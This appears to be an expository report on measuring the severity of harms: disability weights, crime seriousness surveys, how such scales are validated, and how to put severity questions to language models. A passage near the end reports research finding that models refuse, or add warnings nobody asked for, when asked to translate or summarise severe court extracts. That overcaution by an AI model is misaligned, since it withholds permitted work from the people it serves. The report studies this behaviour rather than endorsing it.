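One shortcut is to include death and full health among the states people compare. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) did this in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, with 2,728 people interviewed face to face and 3,188 surveyed online. They rescaled the predicted choice probabilities so that full health was 0 and being dead was 1. They also tried programme questions, the standard gamble and a visual analogue scale, on which people rate a state from 0 to 100.

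| Health state | GBD 2010 | Choices including death | Choices and programmes | Visual analogue | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild acute infection | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.208 |
| Mastectomy | 0.038 | 0.468 | 0.321 | 0.450 | 0.274 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.484 | 0.596 | 0.346 | 0.607 | 0.242 |
| Terminal illness, with medication | 0.508 | 0.733 | 0.376 | 0.637 | 0.443 |

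With death among the choices, only 30% of the health states in the Korean study had weights below 0.4, compared with 85.5% in the GBD study. The Korean weight for mastectomy implies that preventing about 2,100 lifelong cases is worth as much as preventing 1,000 deaths, while the GBD weight implies that it would take about 26,000 cases. The two sets of weights still have a correlation of 0.80, because correlation depends little on a scale's zero and unit.

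Ock and colleagues preferred this method because it was simple and separated mild states from severe ones best. But a good spread doesn't show that death is in the right place. Rescaled choice probabilities depend on how reliably people tell two states apart, not on how much of one they would exchange for the other. It is also odd to ask whether a person with metastatic cancer is "healthier" than a dead person. Almost everyone can answer, but we learn little from their answers about how close the cancer comes to death. The other methods did no better. The standard gamble put metastatic cancer below mastectomy, perhaps because each state received only about 32 answers, and the programme questions placed every state in the narrow range from 0.2 to 0.5.

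### When the anchor questions fail

The same programme questions gave poor results in Europe. For *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) surveyed the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Raising the second programme's number of prevented cases from 1,500 to 10,000 lowers the weight at which the two programmes are equally beneficial from 0.67 to 0.1, so it should have changed many answers. But the share choosing the second programme rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated.

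In Japan, about half of the respondents chose each programme, however severe the illness was. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that the 37,318 members of their paid survey panel gave the questions less attention than the GBD's volunteers did (*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, 2021). Education may also matter, since 93% of the GBD's web respondents had higher education, compared with 25% in the European study and 46% in Japan.

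Time trade-offs failed in a different way in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) asked 677 residents to compare 51 health states in pairs, and to say how many years of life they would give up to avoid one of ten of those states. In the time trade-offs, a treated spinal injury at the neck was the worst of the ten, with a weight of 0.70, and an untreated leg amputation came eighth, with 0.05. In the paired comparisons, the amputation ranked third worst of 51 and the spinal injury thirtieth. The two methods' results were negatively correlated across the ten states, so the researchers discarded the time trade-offs.

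All three teams then borrowed the GBD's anchors. The Europeans and the Cape Town team fitted a smooth curve between their own values and the GBD's weights, while the Japanese team used the GBD's original answers about programmes. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, asked no anchor questions and fitted their values to the GBD's 2013 weights. Borrowing makes the scales comparable, but it hides any disagreement about how bad illness is relative to death. If people in Japan thought every illness was twice as bad relative to death as the GBD's respondents did, their published weights would look the same. Haagsma and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no new information on this trade-off. All four sets of weights therefore rely on the comparison between illness and death made by the GBD's own respondents, most of them educated volunteers.

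### Are the weights universal?

What these surveys can test is whether people in different places agree about illnesses relative to each other. Salomon and colleagues found that each of their surveys had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except the one in Bangladesh, which had 0.75. The institute that coordinates the GBD study concluded that people share "common values for health losses" across cultures. The pooled results include each survey's own answers, though, which raises the correlations somewhat. The later surveys are a better test:

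| Survey | Respondents | Correlation | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four European countries | 30,660 | 0.86 to 0.94 between countries | 141 of 172 weights lie within the GBD 2010 intervals |
| Japan | 37,318 | 0.88 with GBD 2013 | 55 of 226 weights differ by more than a factor of two |
| Netherlands | 3,994 | 0.94 with the European weights | 76 of 140 weights lie outside the European intervals |
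| Cape Town | 677 | about 0.66 with GBD 2010 | forearm fracture, untreated: 0.488 against 0.043 |

The Dutch figure overstates the disagreement because it counts only one study's uncertainty, which makes sampling error look like a difference of opinion. Treatment for newly diagnosed cancer has a Dutch weight of 0.330, which is outside the European interval of 0.222 to 0.303. But the Dutch weight has its own interval, 0.241 to 0.430, which contains the European weight of 0.265.

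The disagreement with the GBD is harder to dismiss in Japan. The Japanese weight for losing a toe is 0.080, 13 times the GBD's. Blindness has a weight of 0.427, compared with 0.187 in the GBD, and mild depression has a weight of 0.060, compared with 0.145. Nomura and colleagues point to an older study in 14 countries, in which informants in Japan also ranked amputation and blindness relatively high and depression relatively low. But some differences are probably due to translation. A moderate acute infection was rated more severe than a severe one (0.424 against 0.242), and its weight is one of the furthest from the GBD's.

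The logit conversion also affects how large such differences look. Adding 0.7 to the logit roughly doubles a weight of 0.01 but raises a weight of 0.6 only to 0.75. The same disagreement in people's choices therefore appears as a factor of two for a mild illness and a factor of 1.25 for a severe one. This may partly explain why *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) found that the weights for mild illnesses in particular often differed by a factor of two or more between studies.

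The wording of a description can affect a condition's weight more than the respondents' nationality does. The GBD's 2010 weight for treated paraplegia was 0.047. The European researchers added incontinence to the description and got a weight of 0.298. The respondents also differed, but a sixfold change is larger than most differences between countries.

The Cape Town results are the strongest evidence against universal weights, because GBD researchers trained the interviewers and supplied the software and the descriptions. Residents considered physical injuries much worse than the GBD's respondents had, and ranked severe intellectual disability as the mildest of the 51 states. Some results look like noise, such as moderate vision loss ranking above blindness, where the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the weight of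 a broken forearm, which was 11 times the GBD's. Poverty alone doesn't explain the low correlation either, since the GBD's survey on Pemba Island in Tanzania agreed closely with the pooled results.

A common set of weights is still useful for comparing countries, because a difference in DALYs then reflects how many people are ill rather than how they answered a survey. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the GBD's 2021 estimates, applies the same weights to every age, sex and location. A government deciding how to spend its own health budget has more reason to use local weights. For 100,000 blind people, the annual loss is 18,700 healthy years using the GBD weight and 42,700 using the Japanese weight.

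### What does "healthier" measure?

The GBD study is meant to measure loss of health, not loss of welfare. Losing a leg may reduce a roofer's welfare much more than a translator's, and disability insurance lessens the loss for both. Salomon and colleagues argue that the health loss is the same in all these cases, and that people in different societies are therefore more likely to agree about it. If the weights measured welfare instead, the GBD's estimate of the burden of paralysis would fall whenever a country built ramps, even if just as many people were paralysed.

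But respondents may not draw this line, or may draw it in the wrong place. A blind woman who runs marathons, for example, could reasonably call herself perfectly healthy. Nord raised this objection in 2013. Haagsma and colleagues offer it as one explanation for a strange result in their survey, in which profound intellectual disability had a lower weight (0.213) than chronic back pain (0.365). People may not think of someone with an intellectual disability as ill. Another possible explanation is that the short descriptions, which left out the name of the condition, didn't convey what it is like.

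Respondents may also count welfare when researchers want them to ignore it. In Lavender Hill, an arm that never healed properly could cost someone their job, and residents may have considered this when judging who was healthier. If so, their weights differ from the GBD's partly because of their living conditions, which the question was supposed to exclude. Asking the same people both "who is healthier?" and "who is worse off?" would show whether they distinguish the two.

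If severity means how bad something is for the person who bears it, the "worse off" question measures it better than the "healthier" question. It is also the only one of the two that works for restrictions on liberty. Someone may be as healthy after a year of home confinement as before it, so the "healthier" question would put the confinement close to 0. Researchers could use a time trade-off to place confinement on the same scale as an illness, by asking people how many years of free and healthy life are as good as ten years in confinement. The answers would depend on people's homes, families and work, as the severity of confinement does.

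## How can a severity scale be validated?

Suppose people say that eight years of free and healthy life are as good as ten years in home confinement. That gives the confinement a weight of 0.2, but nothing so far shows that 0.2 is right. A manufacturer can check a new thermometer against one that already works. Severity has no such reference instrument. Warr, in *Public Perceptions and Reactions to Violent Offending and Victimization*, notes that crimes don't even share a natural unit, although degree of injury or money lost will serve for some of them. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. Going roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, they can:

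1. repeat the measurement with other judges or on another day
2. use the scale to predict comparisons that they left out when building it
3. check pairs in which one harm plainly includes the other
4. check how severity changes with a harm's duration and number of victims
5. measure the same harms by a different method
6. check that the questions work the same way for different groups of people
7. use the scale to predict something outside the survey, such as legal penalties.

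### Repeatability and the effect of averaging

Repeating a survey shows how much of the result is noise. Averages repeat far better than individual answers do. To see why, suppose each person's ratings have a shared part, which everyone has in common, and a personal part, which is unrelated to anyone else's. If the average correlation between two people's ratings is r, the shared part accounts for a proportion r of the variation in each person's ratings. Averaging k people leaves the shared part intact but divides the variance of the personal part by k. The reliability of the average, R, is the shared part's proportion of what remains:

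R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. R is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of k people. If r is 0.2, it grows like this:

| Number of judges | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Averaging the fifty judges' ratings does not make the judges agree more with one another. One judge's ratings still account for only 4% of the variation in another's.

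An average ranking can be perfectly repeatable even when people disagree. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 60% of a country ranks ten harms in one order and 40% ranks them in the reverse order. The average ranks from any two large samples would follow the majority's order and have a correlation of 1, yet two people picked at random would rank the harms in opposite orders almost half the time.

A health ministry that needs a single weight for asthma may still want the average, and that average should be repeatable. But R doesn't show how many people share the average view, or reveal mistakes that everyone makes. If people exaggerate how long someone suffers after losing a leg, the next panel will too, however many judges it has.

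### Predictions and logical checks

A scale built from some comparisons should predict the rest, but the strength of this test depends on which answers the researcher leaves out. Leaving out a random tenth of the answers is a mild test, because other people have usually answered the same pairs. Leaving out every answer about certain pairs tests whether distances along the scale add up. Leaving out every answer from certain people tests whether the scale describes people whose answers weren't used to build it.

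A scale's predictive accuracy should also be compared with the highest accuracy possible. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect scale can predict only 70% of individual answers, so 68% would be excellent. But a scale can predict well while measuring the wrong thing. If respondents judge wrongfulness whenever they are asked about severity, the scale will correctly predict their other answers, but those answers will be about wrongfulness too.

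When one harm includes another, the larger harm should score at least as high. A broken arm and a broken leg together, for example, are at least as bad as the broken arm alone. In the American survey of 60,000 people, a bomb that injured 20 people scored lower than one that injured one person. The list that Warr reprints from the survey contains other failures of this kind. Arson that caused $500,000 of damage scored 22.3, while arson that caused $100,000 scored 24.9. A rape that left injuries needing a doctor scored 20.1, while a rape with no other physical injury scored 25.8.

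The two versions can be shown to different people or to the same person. The test is much easier when one person sees both, because the right answer is then obvious. It would be best to use both designs. If people get the order right only when they see the versions side by side, they understand the difference but their separate ratings don't reflect it. Passing the test in either design does little to show that the gaps between ratings are the right size, since a scale on which death is barely worse than a bruise would also pass.

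Duration and number of victims make a more demanding test because they can be measured in amounts. In New Jersey, 18 months and two years of probation had the same score, so that scale was too coarse to separate them. In the national survey, polluting a water supply scored about twice as high when it killed 20 people as when it killed one. The score should rise, but there is no agreed figure for how much. If severity means total harm, 20 deaths might count 20 times as much as one, but if it means how bad a death is for the person who dies, the number of other victims shouldn't change the score. Unless researchers decide which they mean before the test, they can treat almost any increase as a pass.

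### Comparing methods, and the ceiling on correlations

If paired comparisons and a time trade-off both put blindness far above asthma, it is harder to blame the result on the weaknesses of either method. Researchers usually measure such agreement with a correlation. A low correlation may mean that the methods measure different things, but it may also mean only that they are noisy, because random error in a score lowers its correlation with everything else:

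observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. If they are 0.80 and 0.90, the square root of their product is about 0.85, and the observed correlation should not exceed that even when both methods measure exactly the same property. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.70 by 0.85 gives an estimate of about 0.82 for the correlation without random error.

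This correction assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated. The New Jersey participants read the same description of each sentence before giving numbers and drawing lines, so a misleading phrase could have pushed both answers in the same direction. Part of the agreement would then come from shared error, and the correction would exaggerate the agreement further.

Underestimating reliability also inflates the corrected correlation. The correction scales up the sampling error along with the correlation, so 0.70 give or take 0.10 becomes 0.82 give or take 0.12. The corrected figure estimates how well the two scales would correlate without measurement noise, but real scores always contain some. A court that wants to know how well it can predict one actual set of scores from the other should use the uncorrected 0.70.

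### Do people agree about the seriousness of crimes?

In 1974, Peter Rossi and three colleagues published *The Seriousness of Crimes*, a survey of 125 white and 75 Black residents of Baltimore. Each person rated 80 of 140 offences on a scale from 1 to 9. The average ratings of different social groups were highly correlated, and Rossi and his colleagues concluded that people across society share norms about how serious crimes are. In *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime* (1984), Miethe reanalysed the data and argued that correlations between group averages can hide a great deal of disagreement.

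| Correlation between | All 140 offences | 26 property offences |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white residents' averages | 0.897 | 0.667 |
| One person and everyone's average | 0.567 | 0.419 |
| One person and another | 0.311 | 0.254 |

Averaging explains most of the difference between 0.897 and 0.311. At least 37 Black and 62 white residents rated each offence. If residents within each group agreed about as much as residents did overall, the two groups' averages had reliabilities of about 0.94 and 0.97. With those reliabilities, the highest correlation to expect between the averages is about 0.95, and correcting for this limit raises 0.897 to 0.94. The two groups' averages therefore put the offences in nearly the same order, as Rossi had said, while two residents picked at random agreed rather little, as Miethe had said.

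For property offences, the correction gives contradictory results, so these data can't settle whether Black and white residents disagreed. The correlation of 0.254 between two people implies a ceiling of 0.94, so the observed 0.667 rises only to 0.71, which suggests that the two groups really ordered these offences differently. But Miethe also reports that Black residents' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.215 with their own group's average. Thirty-seven people answering at random would reach 0.16, because each person's rating is part of the average. Correcting with the correlations within each group gives 1.08, which is impossible for a correlation and would mean that noise could explain the whole gap.

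A few extreme offences can also produce a high correlation. Using Robert Figlio's data, Miethe calculated a correlation of 0.962 between the average ratings given by adult and juvenile offenders in institutions, which fell to 0.59 without the assaults. Removing the assaults narrows the range of seriousness, so the same disagreement about each remaining offence produces a lower correlation. The higher figure is still relevant to comparing assaults with lesser crimes, while the lower one is relevant to comparing the lesser crimes with each other.

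Two groups can also rank offences in the same order but give them different ratings. If the ratings matched, a line fitted to one group's averages against the other's would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. In Baltimore the slope was 0.99 but the intercept was −0.37, so white residents rated offences about 0.4 points lower than Black residents did. Miethe found no significant difference in ratings for violent, white-collar or public order offences and took this as absolute consensus. This is weak evidence because the white-collar test used only 13 offences, and Black residents gave slightly higher ratings to 22 of the 30 violent offences.

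The 0.4-point gap could mean that Black residents took crime more seriously, or that they used higher numbers to express the same opinion. The second explanation would be a failure of measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same view give the same answer regardless of their group. If one group adds a fixed amount to every rating, researchers can still compare how the groups order offences and the differences between offences, but not the groups' averages. If one group also spreads its ratings further apart, those differences are no longer comparable either.

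Statistical models such as the many-facet Rasch model can separate a rater's general tendency to give high numbers from the positions of the offences on the scale, but they can't show whether that tendency is a habit or a sincere opinion that all the offences are worse. Differences over particular offences are more informative. Black residents rated false advertising and price-fixing slightly higher than white residents did, but rated embezzlement slightly lower. Because these differences run in both directions, a general preference for high numbers can't explain them.

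Differences between social groups explain only a small part of the disagreement between individuals. Race, sex, education, age, experience of crime and some combinations of these accounted on average for 9% of the variation in ratings of a violent offence and 19% for a "victimless" one such as prostitution. In a sample of 100 people, eight irrelevant variables would account for about 8% by chance, so the 9% for violent offences is little more than chance would produce.

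Jacoby and Cullen (1998), in *The Structure of Punishment Norms*, describe the same pattern in research on crime and punishment generally. Researchers seldom find that everyone agrees or that opinion divides neatly along group lines. Jacoby and Cullen recommend a model that Rossi and Richard Berk developed in the 1980s, which measures how much judgements vary within a person, between people and between groups, so researchers don't have to declare that consensus either exists or doesn't.

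Other defenders of consensus claim only that people agree on the order of cases. The legal scholar Paul Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, argues that people agree about which of several offenders deserves more blame, even though they don't agree on the specific sentence. Two studies looked for the limits of this agreement on core wrongdoing and didn't find them. Responding to critics, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban concede in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* that their earlier discussions must not have been careful enough, and explain their method more fully. The critics, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman, reply that this method deliberately excluded the disputed aspects of the core offences.

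If the objection is right, the agreement is real, but the researchers found it in cases from which they had removed the most likely sources of disagreement. The agreement is also about blame, so it may not hold for severity.

How closely groups need to agree depends on how the scale will be used. Miethe thinks that groups must agree on the actual numbers if ratings are to be converted into sentences, but that agreement on relative positions is probably enough for allocating police or prosecutors. The second claim holds only if the police are deciding which type of offence to deal with first. Suppose one group scores a theft 1 and an assault 4, while another group adds 2 to every score and makes them 3 and 6. The groups' scores correlate perfectly, but the first group rates the assault as four times as severe as the theft, and the second rates it as twice as severe.

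### The problem of the criterion

Predicting something outside the survey looks like the strongest test of a severity scale, because the survey's wording can't affect the outcome. Legal penalties are the usual choice. The thesis *Legal Sanctions and the Consensus of Crime Seriousness* compared a local seriousness scale with the penalties in the Virginia Code and found a correlation of 0.70.

Severity may account for only part of that figure. Legislators consider intent as well as harm, and so do people who rate seriousness. In an earlier analysis of the Baltimore data, Miethe found that the type of harm, intent and the victim's consent together explained over 71% of the variation in average ratings. People may also learn how serious a crime is from the sentence it usually gets. In that case, the scale predicts the law partly because the law has shaped people's answers.

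Prices also depend on judgements of severity. A jury awarding compensation for a lost leg and a buyer deciding what to pay for a safer car both have to judge how bad the harm is. Expert opinion is more obviously a judgement. In *Crime Seriousness Scales*, Hoffman and Hardyman (1986) compared the national survey's scores with the index that the US Parole Commission used to grade offences, and they presented the public's ratings as feedback for policymakers. Someone validating the survey could make the same comparison but treat the Commission's index as the standard. The correlation would be identical, and it wouldn't show which of the two needed correcting.

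Validating a severity scale raises what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. We need a reliable method to know which judgements of severity are right, but to know that a method is reliable, we have to compare its results with judgements we already know are right. Agreement between ratings, criminal sentences and prices mainly shows that a society's judgements are coherent. It is evidence that they are true to the extent that they have different sources of error. Agreement between legislators and survey respondents who read the same newspapers is weaker evidence than agreement between people who imagine a harm and people who have lived with it. What people do to avoid a harm is another criterion, though their actions also depend on how bad they expect it to be.

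The inclusion test largely avoids this problem, because we don't need a court sentence, a price or an expert to know that a broken arm and a broken leg together are at least as bad as the broken arm alone. Passing the test proves little, but a scale that clearly rates the broken arm alone as worse is flawed, even if it predicts court decisions well.

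## How should severity questions be put to a language model?

Survey researchers can usually ask each person a few dozen questions, once, while a language model will answer the same question thousands of times, in any order or wording. Marks and Vollberg paid about $70 for all the answers in their main experiments. At that price, researchers can afford most of the checks that surveys of people have to limit. Researchers need these checks because the format of a question can change a model's answer several-fold.

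### Whose judgement to ask for

A researcher can ask a model how it would feel to spend a month in jail, how most people would rate that month, or how bad the month would be for the person who serves it. Marks and Vollberg asked in the first person because they wanted to see how each model itself turns outcomes into feelings, and they were comparing the results with experiments in which people rated their own feelings. But a model can't serve a month in jail, so no one can check its answer against its experience.

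Predictions of human judgement are easier to check, since the researcher can put the same question to a sample of people. The researcher has to specify which people, because offenders and judges in Kentucky would have accepted very different amounts of probation to avoid prison. An accurate prediction will also reproduce people's mistakes, such as overestimating how long a loss will hurt. To measure severity itself, the researcher should ask which harm is worse for whoever bears it. These wordings may well produce different scales. Marks and Vollberg suggest testing whether ratings change when models report a user's feelings instead of their own.

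### Position bias and its correction

Paired comparison doesn't require a model to use a numerical scale, but it is vulnerable to position bias. Suppose a model compares jail with home confinement many times. It calls jail worse in 80% of its answers when jail comes first in the question, but in only 40% when jail comes second. The Bradley–Terry model can account for this with one extra term, b, for the effect of position:

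ln(p / (1 − p)) = s₁ − s₂ + b when jail comes first

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s₁ − s₂ − b when jail comes second

The odds of choosing jail are 4 to 1 in one order and 2 to 3 in the other, and their logarithms are 1.39 and −0.41. The average of the logarithms, 0.49, is the distance between the penalties and corresponds to a 62% chance of choosing jail. Half their difference, 0.90, is b, so listing a penalty first multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 2.4, compared with a question that has no position bias.

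Averaging the two percentages gives 60%, which is almost the same. The methods differ more when the model nearly always makes the same choice in one of the orders. If it chose jail 99% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, averaging the percentages would give about 80%, but averaging the log-odds would give 92%.

Some researchers instead keep an answer only if the model chooses the same item in both orders. In the first example, a model that answers once in each order will choose jail both times in 32% of cases and home confinement both times in 12%, and its answers will conflict in the other 56%. Jail is chosen in 73% of the consistent cases, which gives log-odds of 0.98. This is twice the corrected value of 0.49, because requiring two matching answers multiplies the odds from the two orders together. The doubling doesn't affect a ranking, but it makes the whole scale twice as wide.

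Correcting for position bias cannot recover how far apart two penalties are in severity if the model always chooses whichever comes first. The log-odds are then infinite, with opposite signs in the two orders, and the researcher learns only that the difference in severity is too small to overcome the bias.

### How often models contradict themselves

In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) asked six models which of two texts was better, showing each pair in both orders. There were 100 texts of each type, including advertising slogans, short poems and scientific abstracts, so each model judged 4,950 pairs per type. Li estimated each model's error rate from how far its results departed from a perfect ranking. For meaningful texts, most estimates were between 0 and 20%. For paragraphs of random or invented words, they were between 20% and 50%,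 which makes sense if neither text is better.

These error rates may be too low. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini on poems was 13%. If every answer had an independent 13% chance of being wrong, swapping the order should have changed the preferred poem in about 23% of pairs (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). It changed in 39%, which would require an error rate of about 27%. One likely reason is that Li treats every pair as equally prone to error, while position bias mostly affects texts of similar quality. Mistakes between closely ranked texts barely change a ranking, so a method that infers errors from the ranking will miss many of them.

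"Error" here means inconsistency, so a model with a low error rate can still give unusual answers. When Li ranked the slogans by each model's answers, no two models' rankings correlated above 0.34. The error estimates also changed by 35% to 39% on average when Li altered the prompt, for example by translating it into Chinese. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the quality of a poem is probably more a matter of taste than the severity of an injury is. A severity study should therefore measure its own rate of contradictions instead of relying on these figures.

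Li also argues that rankings from paired comparisons become less reliable as the number of texts grows, because each text is less likely to get exactly the right score. This standard is harsh, because with 100 texts and a uniform error rate of 10%, a typical text would still be ranked within about three places of its true position, even though hardly any would get their exact score.

### Ranking extracts from Swiss court rulings

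*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used paired comparisons to rank court documents by severity. The researchers needed a set of grave passages to study how often models refuse to translate or summarise disturbing criminal cases. They selected passages by severity because picking those that certain models refused would have tied the test to those models and, in their view, given an advantage to similar ones.

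Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Large) compared 648 extracts from rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded an abstention when the two answers differed. About 12 comparisons per extract, a small fraction of the 209,628 possible pairs, were enough to fit a Bradley–Terry scale. Rankings from different subsets of the models put roughly six pairs in seven in the same order (Kendall's tau of about 0.73).

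Part of this agreement may come from the instructions. All three judges received the same list of criteria in order of weight, starting with how explicit and graphic the description was, followed by physical violence, sexual content, how vulnerable the victims were and how many there were. These criteria measure how disturbing a passage is more than how bad the harm was for the victim. One sentence about a killing could rank below a detailed account of an assault that the victim survived. The criteria may also help explain why 89 of the 100 top-ranked extracts were in the category of sexual content or minors. A specialist confirmed that a sample of the extracts was representative of such cases, but this didn't test their ranking.

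### When a model refuses

Wuhrmann and colleagues found that when models were asked to summarise extracts, refusals and unrequested warnings were concentrated among the extracts ranked most severe. Models asked to rate the extracts could easily respond the same way. If a researcher drops the refusals, the scale loses data at its most severe end, where mistakes may do the most harm.

Counting a refusal as the highest rating isn't a good solution either, because refusals depend on more than severity. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests to translate extracts into French but 1.9% of those into German. The two models that refused often did so more when the instruction was in the language of the extract than in that of the translation.

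Asking again can recover some answers, since about a quarter of the variation in the models' behaviour was random from one attempt to the next. But the recovered answers may not be typical. Suppose a model would rate an assault 70 in half of its runs and 90 in the other half, but refuses in half of the runs that would have produced a 90. The recorded ratings would average about 77 instead of 80. Researchers can report the refusal rate for each harm and recalculate the scale with the missing ratings set first to the lowest plausible value and then to the highest.

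### Rating one item or a whole list

For numerical ratings, the most important choice is how many items the model sees at once. Marks and Vollberg had nine chat models rate how they would feel about winning or losing 20 sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). They fitted a power function like Stevens's to each model's ratings, with separate values for gains and losses:

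size of rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the size of the rating for £1, and ρ is the exponent. If ρ is 1, ratings grow in proportion to the amount of money.

When each sum was in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini, for example, rated winning £12 only about 13% higher than winning 20p. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano also rated the sums one at a time with their earlier answers shown, and separately rated all 40 gains and losses in one list. The last column of this table is calculated from the exponents for losses.

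| Model | What it saw | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Losing £10 compared with losing £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | one sum | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.5 times as bad |
| Kimi K2.5 | one sum and earlier answers | 0.56 | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | the whole list | 0.96 | 0.87 | 7.4 times |
| GPT-5 nano | one sum | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5 nano | one sum and earlier answers | 0.34 | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
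| GPT-5 nano | the whole list | 0.98 | 0.98 | 9.5 times |

A researcher could therefore report that GPT-5 nano rates losing £10 as either 1.5 or 9.5 times as bad as losing £1. Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern when the two models rated rises and falls in share prices. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when the models rated items one at a time and 0.98 to 0.99 when they rated a whole list together.

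People's ratings also depend on which other items they see, but the limits of the scale may add to the problem here. A model that is shown one sum has no information about how large the others will be. If it rates winning £1 at 27, as GPT-5 nano did on average, it can't rate winning £10 ten times higher on a scale that stops at 50. The limits can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o mini rated losing £1 at about −30, which left plenty of room for lower ratings, yet it rated larger losses almost the same. Repeating the experiment on a scale with no upper or lower limit would show how much the limits matter.

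The nearly proportional ratings from the whole list aren't necessarily better. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the amount as its rating, giving 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Most harms have no number to copy, so a list of injuries might not produce such a regular scale. A list of prison terms might produce one if the model copied the number of months. Restating the terms in weeks would reveal the copying, because ratings that measure severity should stay the same.

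Showing the model its earlier answers is a compromise, because separate runs of the same model differed widely when it was shown them. At one extreme, ratings grew almost in proportion to the amount of money, and at the other they hardly grew at all. The first few ratings probably set the pattern for the rest.

A ratio from a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which items the model saw together. If the severity ratio between jail and a curfew is to inform a decision, it should at least stay about the same when other penalties are added to or removed from the list. The order of the penalties is likely to be more stable, although with an exponent of 0.01 the ratings differ so little that rounding could erase even the order.

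### Gains, losses and gambles

People usually give losses about twice as much weight as equal gains when they choose between gambles. In the experiment that Marks and Vollberg adapted, however, people rated their feelings about the two as roughly equal in strength. When shown one sum at a time, eight of the nine models rated winning £1 more strongly than losing £1. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. Llama 3.1 70B, the exception, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that.

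In an earlier version of the experiment, Marks and Vollberg found the same tendency to make wins sound better in a base model, which had learned to continue text but hadn't been further trained, as chat models are, to give answers that people like. That training could still contribute, but they suggest that models may pick up the tendency from written language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. The evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one base model and an older prompt.

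The asymmetry also depended on the format. In the whole-list condition, it disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5. When someone weighs a burden against a benefit, such as the severity of a curfew against the value of a safer street, separate ratings could favour the benefit merely because it is a gain.

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when it was worth more on average, which doesn't match its separate ratings. It rated winning £1 at about 27 and winning £10 at about 39, so an even chance of £10 would be worth about 19, less than a guaranteed £1. Across the nine models, losses weighed between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains in choices, which is little or no loss aversion by human standards.

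Marks and Vollberg avoid concluding that the models' ratings are unrelated to their choices, because a choice always puts two outcomes side by side. When the models rated outcomes together, their ratings also became nearly proportional to the money and mostly lost their bias towards gains.

### Durations and amounts in the question

Severity questions often include quantities, such as the length of a prison sentence, and a model may represent quantities in an orderly way without comparing them correctly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) studied this mainly in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing, so telling 100 from 110 is about as hard as telling 10 from 11. In the models' internal representations of numbers, durations and distances,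 the spacing between two quantities similarly depended on their ratio.

Llama 3 8B was right in 78.5% of comparisons between quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", but in only 47.9% of those between durations and 49.7% of those between distances, which is no better than guessing. Mistral 7B did no better on either. The durations and distances came in mixed units, so a model might have to compare a year with 200 days. Cacioli didn't run the planned single-unit version, so the failures may reflect trouble converting units. A severity study can avoid this problem by giving all prison sentences in the same unit.

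Mistral 7B was also right in exactly 50% of comparisons between plain numbers, such as 47 and 83, because it chose by position alone. Yet both models were right more than 97% of the time on another set of number comparisons in the same study, so the failure probably came more from the prompt than from an inability to compare numbers. Researchers can catch such failures by including a few pairs with obvious answers, such as two months in jail and three months in the same jail. If a model fails on those, its other answers to that prompt probably don't measure severity either.

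The models' orderly internal structure doesn't solve these problems. Cacioli altered the models' internal states along the direction that tracked numerical size and checked whether their answers changed. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, this had about four times as much effect as altering the states in random directions. In a later layer, where the structure was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. Researchers who found a severity scale inside a model would still need to show that the model used it to answer questions.

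### Probabilities, temperature and reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. If the model has to answer with "A" or "B", a researcher can use the probabilities of those two answers to measure how strong its preference is from a single request. Many services don't provide these probabilities, so researchers often repeat the question and count how many times the model gives each answer.

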